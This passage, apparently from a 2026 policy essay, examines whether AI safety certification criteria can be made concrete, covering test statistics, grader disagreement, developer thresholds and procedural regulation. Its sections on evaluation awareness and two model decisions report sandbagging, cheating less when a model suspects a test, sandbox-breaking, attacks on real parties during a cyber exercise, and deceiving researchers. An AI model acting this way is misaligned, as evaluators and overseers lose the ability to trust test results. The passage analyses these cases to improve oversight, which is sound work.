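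The measure also becomes imprecise when a model has solved most of the available tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safety framework had set a threshold at 24 hours, a certifier could not have told from that result whether the model had crossed it.

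### Graders that disagree

Human experts are expensive, so testers often have a language model grade the answers. These graders can be very consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark's official scoring compared the final database with the correct one, while an AI judge read the transcript and decided whether the agent had done its job. When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the official scoring only 56.2 percent of the time.

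Human annotators then labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The AI judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on the setup. A judge built on a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also wrongly failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed when the task called for no change.

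Eleven cases is a small sample, and the simple rule needed an answer key that a real company would not have. The criterion "the AI judge passes the agent" would have been almost perfectly concrete here, since two certifiers using the same judge would have agreed nearly every time. But they would also have approved nearly every forbidden change.

Certifiers that use different AI judges might not agree on whether a model passes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges rated 198 answers to medical questions and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65. Yet the choice of judge changed a model's rate of appropriate answers by up to about 20 percentage points. If a criterion required 80 percent, the same model could pass with 85 under one certifier's judge and fail with 65 under another's. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build web applications,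 found that pairs of human reviewers agreed on 88.6 to 93.6 percent of the steps they checked, while GPT-5.2 agreed with the other three AI graders on only 33.1 to 38.8 percent.

AI judges seem to agree more when the criteria are more precise. *WHBench* (2026) had two AI judges grade answers about women's health. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.641 on whether an answer followed the instructions, but only 0.153 on "equity", a much vaguer criterion. The judges gave the same equity label 91.7 percent of the time, but kappa can still be low if nearly every answer gets the same label, because two judges would then usually match by chance. A certifier who published only the 91.7 percent would make the criterion look far more reliable than it was.

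The two judges also disagreed on nearly half of the overall verdicts (correct, partly correct or incorrect), yet they ranked the models in almost the same order. AI graders may therefore be good enough to compare models before they are good enough to decide whether a model should pass.

### Showing that a model can, and that it cannot

One success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. Failures on other tests could not disprove that result. A certifier can investigate whether the testers gave too much help or a model had memorized the solution, either of which would weaken the evidence.

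Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. The tester has to rule out every prompt, tool and training method that a capable attacker might try, including ones not yet invented. The best available evidence is that skilled people tried hard to elicit the ability and failed, but that result depends partly on the testers' own skill and methods.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's occasional misreading of subtle instructions, its poor choices in an open-ended research task, past trends and some information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident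 assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. In November, METR (2026) was again "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's November summary before METR approved the final text.

Developers also hedge their own findings. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

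A model might also underperform deliberately, which testers call sandbagging. Its score would look the same as that of a model without the ability. Better elicitation may reveal more of what the model can do, but testers cannot be sure they have found everything.

A certifier can avoid claiming too much by certifying how hard testers tried to get a model to do a task, rather than that the model can't do it. For example, another certifier can check the claim that "a team of five specialists spent ten days with an unfiltered version of the model and did not complete the task." How reassuring this is depends on how the team compares with the attackers the public worries about.

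### What 300 clean trials can show

For the cyberattack claim, 300 clean trials still left open a failure rate of 1 percent. A short calculation shows where that figure comes from. Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails on any one attempt. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves open at the usual 95 percent confidence level, set that chance equal to 5 percent:

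(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, a tester would still see no failures in 300 trials about one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
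| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

Making 3,000 attempts is practical with automated testing but would be very expensive with skilled human testers. A few failures also raise the upper bound on the true failure rate. If a filter let through 5 of 1,000 requests, the measured rate would be 0.5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.05 percent.

A filter that rarely fails on a single attempt may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A certifier therefore has to know both how often the filter fails and whether the developer limits repeated attempts or bans suspicious accounts.

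The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might write 10 basic requests and reword each 30 times. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has run only 10 independent trials, and a clean record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent. Meeting a criterion that required 300 prompts without specifying how they should differ would therefore show very little.

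Testers who run only a few trials can miss fairly common behavior. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. AISI's human experts usually test each scenario only once, according to its guide.

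### When a model recognizes the test

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test. Recent models can often tell tests from real use. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognized 96 percent of test prompts as tests and behaved perfectly on those. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. Twelve clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 22 percent, whereas the tester would have reported an upper limit of 1 percent. If the model recognized every test, the trials would put no upper limit on its failure rate outside tests.

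The 96 percent in this example comes from AISI's testing of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in December, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility is much weaker than recognizing a test and changing behavior because of it, so 22 percent is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

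Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use, and scored their answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so testers can also underestimate awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

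It is less clear how much awareness changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. A tester who saw only the 7 percent figure would have missed most of the cheating. The experiment took a couple of days and used one cheating task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

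Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) put models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the obviously artificial tasks may also have been easier to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that passing the test might require refusing, then went ahead anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such suspicions in open-weight models' written reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

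A model's awareness of being tested can make good results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

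The models that followed Mythos 5 may have learned to respect the boundary, or they may respect it mainly when they suspect a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of these models' better behavior each explanation accounts for, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic has looked for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in what it writes. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, its investigators found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much those choices changed, or in which direction. For certification, the objection seems right to me, because a certifier could not correct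 a failure rate with the 43 percent alone.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Because awareness of a test can make behavior better or worse, a certifier cannot correct the results by adding a standard margin.

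*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) instead proposes that once testers have shown that a model behaves differently under test, any safety claim should cover only the conditions that the evidence supports. A certifier could report that a model refused 300 harmful requests and that, in 200 of those cases, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Readers would learn less than they wanted to, but they would not mistake the result for a failure rate in ordinary use.

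### Where testing is more mature

Testers are better at measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, studied only whether models can recognize tests. They left out how often models think about being tested and act on it, because they consider measuring such tendencies a much newer problem.

Cybersecurity testing is probably the most mature. Testers can build realistic networks without endangering anyone, and a computer can check whether an attack worked. Chemistry and biology are further behind. Testers can measure a model's knowledge with expert questions, but they cannot safely find out whether a novice with the model could make a weapon. Tests of safeguards fall in between, since they can prove that a weakness exists but provide much weaker evidence that none exists.

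Comparisons over time are also fairly dependable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, in areas that include these three sciences. Such a record can show that an ability is growing quickly, even if no single score can establish whether a model is safe.

The abilities relevant to automating AI research are "getting harder to measure", according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend, is probably the least mature area of testing, because it concerns how a model tends to behave over long periods and in situations that testers may not foresee. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of its Claude Mythos Preview model before allowing wider internal use of it as an agent. The most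 worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A certifier who had relied on the 24-hour review would have missed that behavior.

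## Can risk limits and adequate safeguards be written down precisely?

To judge from a test score whether a model is safe, a certifier needs a capability threshold, a safeguard requirement for models that cross it, and a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of the harm that could still occur with the safeguards running. For example, if a model can break into a defended company network unaided, its filters might have to block 99.9 percent of attack requests, and the remaining chance that it helps cause a billion-dollar attack might have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

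Nobody can judge whether 99.9 percent is strict enough without knowing how much risk is tolerable and how many people will attempt attacks. Yet in practice, developers define the limit on remaining risk least precisely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish capability thresholds and describe their safeguards more loosely, but none of their safety frameworks puts a number on the risk that may remain.

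### How three developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

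Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, but the company covers cyber offense in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53.

Two certifiers could easily disagree about what OpenAI means by "many" and "critical". Suppose testers give a model 20 well-defended systems and it breaks into six of them unaided. One certifier counts six as "many". The other replies that the model failed on most of the systems, and that none of the six is "critical" because none runs a hospital or a power grid.

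Google's wording is harder still to apply because it describes a consequence instead of an ability. A certifier would have to estimate the expected harm from a model before deciding whether it had crossed the threshold, although capability thresholds are meant to make that estimate unnecessary. Google also uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. These may be more exact, but the framework contains no figures for them.

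Certifiers would also need to agree on the burden of proof. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had them. In the 25 days between, a certifier who treats a threshold as crossed until the developer rules it out would have recorded a crossing, while one who waits for positive evidence would not. The difference matters because OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. By August 18, OpenAI was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

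All three companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Developer | Ability that crosses the threshold | Speed of progress that crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Progress in AI abilities doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
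| OpenAI ("Critical") | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at roughly comparable cost | A separate, lower threshold: use of the model makes AI progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates |

If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, that could cross Anthropic's threshold but would fall short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. Google would have to decide whether the acceleration was substantial.

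Anthropic's number makes its threshold more concrete, but the company has had trouble deciding what to count. In April it clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI abilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) had already reported in February that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

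A criterion can also be precise but impossible to measure with current science. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in computation between the models it had tested and the point where they might become dangerous. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Certifiers would have agreed on what the sixfold figure meant but could not have measured the buffer. Anthropic replaced the figure with a more general requirement in October 2024.

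### What aviation and nuclear regulators can calculate

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) proposed setting limits on risk directly. Under such a limit, a model might be allowed to add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine release decisions directly. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

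Regulators in other industries already set precise risk limits. Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, each failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived that figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

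The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. No reactor has run that long, so engineers calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and from the combinations of failures that would damage the core.

AI developers don't have comparable records. They also face attackers, who, unlike mechanical faults, adapt after engineers fix a weakness. Even aviation regulators don't apply the billion-hour figure to software errors, because nobody can reliably calculate how often an undiscovered programming error will cause a failure. Instead, they ask manufacturers to follow stricter development procedures for more critical software.

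### A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a legislature borrowed the nuclear figure and ruled that a model must not add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. A certifier could estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

annual risk = P(attempt) × P(material help) × P(safeguard failure)

P(attempt) is the chance that a group tries to use the model for such an attack during the year. P(material help) is the chance that the group would succeed with the unfiltered model but fail without it. P(safeguard failure) is the chance that the group gets past the safeguards. For simplicity, the example is limited to at most one attempt a year.

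| | Certifier A | Certifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Material help | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| Safeguard failure | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Annual risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Both certifiers can defend their numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and suggests looking at precedents such as NotPetya, the malware that did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017. Certifier A notes that attacks on that scale are rare. Certifier B also considers criminal gangs that have never carried one out but might try with better tools. A believes that attackers mostly lack patience and money, which a model can't supply. B points to models that have broken into hardened test networks unaided. A uses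 the 1 percent failure rate inferred from 300 trials without a failure, while B expects attackers to find methods that the testers missed.

Their estimates differ by factors of 5, 4 and 10, which multiply to 200. Much smaller disagreements could also change the verdict. If each of A's three probabilities were actually 26 percent higher than estimated, the risk would be right at the limit. Current tests cannot measure any of these probabilities that accurately.

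A's 1 percent also applies to a single request. If the developer let the group keep trying, it would have a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once in 300 independent attempts. A's estimate would then be about 1 in 210, and the model would fail.

The attackers who are best at defeating safeguards may also be the ones who need the model least. If a certifier multiplies the safeguards' average failure rate across all users by the help a beginner would get, the result may not describe any real group. The certifier could get a better estimate by assessing amateurs, criminal gangs and state agencies separately and then combining the results, but that would require more numbers, most of them just as uncertain.

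The two certifiers would still disagree if they worked backward from the limit, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. The highest tolerable chance of material help equals the limit divided by the product of the other two probabilities. That is 10 percent with A's figures and 0.2 percent with B's, so they would set very different capability thresholds.

A regulator could make certifiers agree more often by prescribing some of the inputs, such as the chance of an attempt. This would make the criterion more concrete, but it would be meaningful only if the prescribed numbers were roughly right. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. Twenty models that each added a 1 in 10,000 risk would together add about 1 in 500. Aviation regulators divided their total risk limit among possible failures, but no regulator has done the same for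 AI models.

The calculation is still worth doing because it shows where A and B disagree. If a developer had to publish its three estimates and the reasons for them, a certifier could check the arithmetic and test the most important assumptions. Readers could then see that A and B disagree most about the safeguards, and ask for more safeguard tests. A "pass" alone, from either certifier, would not show how much the verdict depended on judgment.

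### What makes a safeguard adequate?

Testers examine safeguards by attacking them. Red teams, groups that play the attacker, search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer wants it to refuse. Developers also run automated attacks and pay bounties to outsiders who find weaknesses. Security specialists try to break into the company's systems to check how well the model weights are protected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

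At Google, staff combine test results with an assessment of likely attackers, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model has reached one of Google's critical thresholds, the body also considers a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, welcomes several changes but objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

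Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on whom it has to stop. A red team might report that ten people found two jailbreaks in 200 hours and that the developer fixed both. That might be reassuring if the concern is a lone amateur, but a state agency could have hundreds of people search for jailbreaks for a year. If a model could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer protect it against individuals and small teams. If it could help create new ones, Anthropic recommends protection against well-resourced groups too.

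Adequacy also depends on the alternatives available to an attacker. When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Suppose Google decides in March that its own model's filter lets through too much misuse, and in April a rival releases a similar model with almost no filter. Google could now reasonably conclude that releasing its model would add little risk, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed and the world has become more dangerous. This reasoning has some merit, since a strict filter protects few people if attackers can use another model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all. Anthropic also allows arguments about marginal risk, but it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute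 terms. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

Developers also disagree with legislators about how bad a harm has to be before it counts. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would be below OpenAI's economic threshold but far above the $1 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A certifier could therefore find the same safeguards adequate under the company's definition and inadequate under the bill's.

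Security requirements can look more exact than they are. Google recommends "Security level 2+" for models that cross its cyber threshold. This builds on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which ranks protection by how capable an attacker it should withstand. But Google adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of concrete measures, and RAND's researchers warn that even those lists are not a complete standard. Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what other developers provide for similar models. A certifier who confirmed "level 2+" would therefore have made many judgments that can't be seen from the label.

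Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to check. The company promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users type and what the model writes. A certifier could run the same attacks against the old filters and the new ones. Two certifiers would probably agree on which did better, but the comparison wouldn't establish that the old filters were good enough.

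### Europe lets developers choose their own limits

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide whether severe risks are acceptable, but lets them set the acceptance criteria.

For each risk, a developer normally defines tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable and why that method is sound. It must leave a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, it can use other criteria.

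Two developers with identical models could therefore both follow the Code even if one released its model and the other held it back. A certifier could check that each had measurable tiers and respected them. European officials can question a developer's reasons, but they have no common limit to judge them against. This arrangement avoids locking in a bad number, and it at least forces each developer to commit to a limit and defend it.

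METR (2025) published a safety framework template, based mainly on this chapter, with example language and blanks for the developer to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could complete every section, including the one on risk tiers, and still set the tiers too high.

The Code also adds to the definitions in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Code and for California's law, defines cyber offense to include significantly lowering the barriers for attackers. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much more demanding. A certifier would have to specify which of the two documents its verdict refers to.

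### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would have to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026, in the third version of the policy.

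Anthropic (2026) gave immature evaluation science as one reason for the change. It wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that the science was not developed enough to provide "dispositive answers" about whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't establish that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

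Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the concern that one company might be unable to build the safeguards at the higher levels alone. On the safeguards, it pointed to RAND's assessment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses alone leaves less careful ones to set the pace.

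Competition and cost probably mattered more than the state of evaluation science. Anthropic had already dealt with uncertain test results by adding the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had decided whether the model crossed the threshold. Its main complaint was that the uncertainty weakened the case for action by other companies and governments. Anthropic could also have kept the commitment by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it says it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

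The change makes a certifier's job harder. Under the old policy, a certifier could check whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's protection is weaker than theirs. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

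A certifier would need to know about rivals' unreleased models and safeguards to judge whether Anthropic had kept these commitments. Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information itself. It plans to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review will cover procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October, because of its own safety standards. The model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels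 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The decision suggests that an internal standard can be meaningful, since one that existed only for show would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

But an outsider could not have reached the same verdict from OpenAI's published criteria. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for its "research categories", which include deception that undermines safeguards. Two certifiers with the same test results could have disagreed about whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people too often to be released.

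OpenAI could make such decisions easier to check by recording, before the tests begin, which tasks it will use and how much deception it will tolerate. A certifier could then confirm that the company applied the same limit to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month, and did not relax it for the next model. Whether the limit was strict enough would still be a matter of judgment.

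## Do checks on procedures improve safety or only produce paperwork?

Certifiers can already check whether a developer set its limits before testing and kept to them, by reading logs and interviewing staff, even though researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous abilities. Regulators of food, chemicals and medical devices have relied on procedural checks like this for decades, so there is some evidence about when such checks reduce harm.

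### When it makes sense to regulate management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A management-based rule targets planning. It requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry it out. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Type of rule | What it targets | Meat plant | AI developer |
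|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Actions | Use a specified method to chill the meat | Run a specified filter on every request |
| Performance-based | Results | Keep Salmonella in test samples below a set level | Miss no more than one attack request in a thousand |
| Management-based | Planning | Find the points where meat could become contaminated, set limits and record the checks | Work out how people could misuse the model, choose safeguards and record the tests |

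A performance-based rule works well when the regulator can measure results easily. A technology-based rule works well when companies' operations are similar and change slowly, because the regulator can find one good method and require it everywhere. If results are hard to measure and operations vary or change quickly, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for regulating management.

Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes, and a rule requiring a particular misuse filter might be out of date within a year. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator with enough expert staff could study each in detail. Officials could not do that under the US workplace rule on chemical accidents, which covered more than 25,000 facilities.

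A developer's engineers also know things that regulators don't, such as which customers receive a version without filters and which tests staff cut short when a release was running late. A management-based rule uses that knowledge by requiring the company to do the analysis. Managers may comply more willingly with rules they wrote themselves, and companies can try different methods. Legislators can also adopt such a rule before anyone has agreed on a measure of safety.

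American meat plants work under a rule of this kind. Government inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant draws a flow chart of its production and works out what could contaminate the meat at each step. It picks the points where it can control these hazards, such as a cooking stage, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. Staff then take and record readings, and correct the process when a reading falls outside the limit. Inspectors can examine the plan and the records, but the plant chooses the control points and the limits.

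A developer's safety framework has much the same structure, with thresholds in place of temperatures. But a meat plant can look up the temperature that kills Salmonella. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs a similar system for seafood, publishes recommended controls and expects a company that uses different ones to show scientifically that they work. Neither a developer choosing a capability threshold nor a certifier reviewing that choice has comparable science to draw on.

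### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-based approach to AI. It is a standard for an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organization controls the AI it builds or uses. An auditor checks, among other things, whether:

- senior managers have adopted an AI policy and made named people responsible for it;
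- the organization has a method for assessing AI risks, uses it and keeps the results;
- it has considered how its systems could affect individuals and society;
- it has compared its own controls with the 38 in the standard's annex and justified leaving any out;
- it audits itself, reports the findings to management and corrects the problems.

The annex includes controls on data quality, event logs and incident reporting. The organization also has to document how it tests a system and which criteria it applies, so an auditor would ask to see the release criteria and proof that staff used them. A developer that required its model to refuse 60 percent of harmful requests could satisfy this control as easily as one that required 99.9 percent. The auditor could object if 60 percent contradicted the developer's own risk assessment, but the standard sets no minimum figure.

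The certificate applies to the management system, not to any model. The organization also defines the certificate's scope, so a reader has to check whether it includes the division that trains new models or only the commercial product.

Such a certificate has some value, because a company that cannot name the person who approves releases, or that ignores its own audits, will probably miss dangers that a better-run company would catch. But the standard has no specific tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because ISO/IEC wrote it for every kind of organization that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot. A criterion written for frontier developers can be much more precise.

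### Verifying one procedure

Consider again the developer that says its safeguards stop unskilled people from getting material help with cyberattacks. A criterion for the procedure behind that claim might be:

"Before releasing a model or changing its misuse filter, the developer has at least five testers, none of whom report to the product's managers, attack the filter for a combined 200 hours. Before starting, the testers record a test plan and a limit on successful attacks. They log every attempt. If successful attacks exceed the limit, the developer does not release that version until it has fixed the filter and a new round of tests meets the same limit."

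A certifier could verify a year's compliance in seven steps:

1. **List the releases.** The certifier takes the list from the system that sends software to customers, not from the safety team. It shows 20 releases and filter changes.
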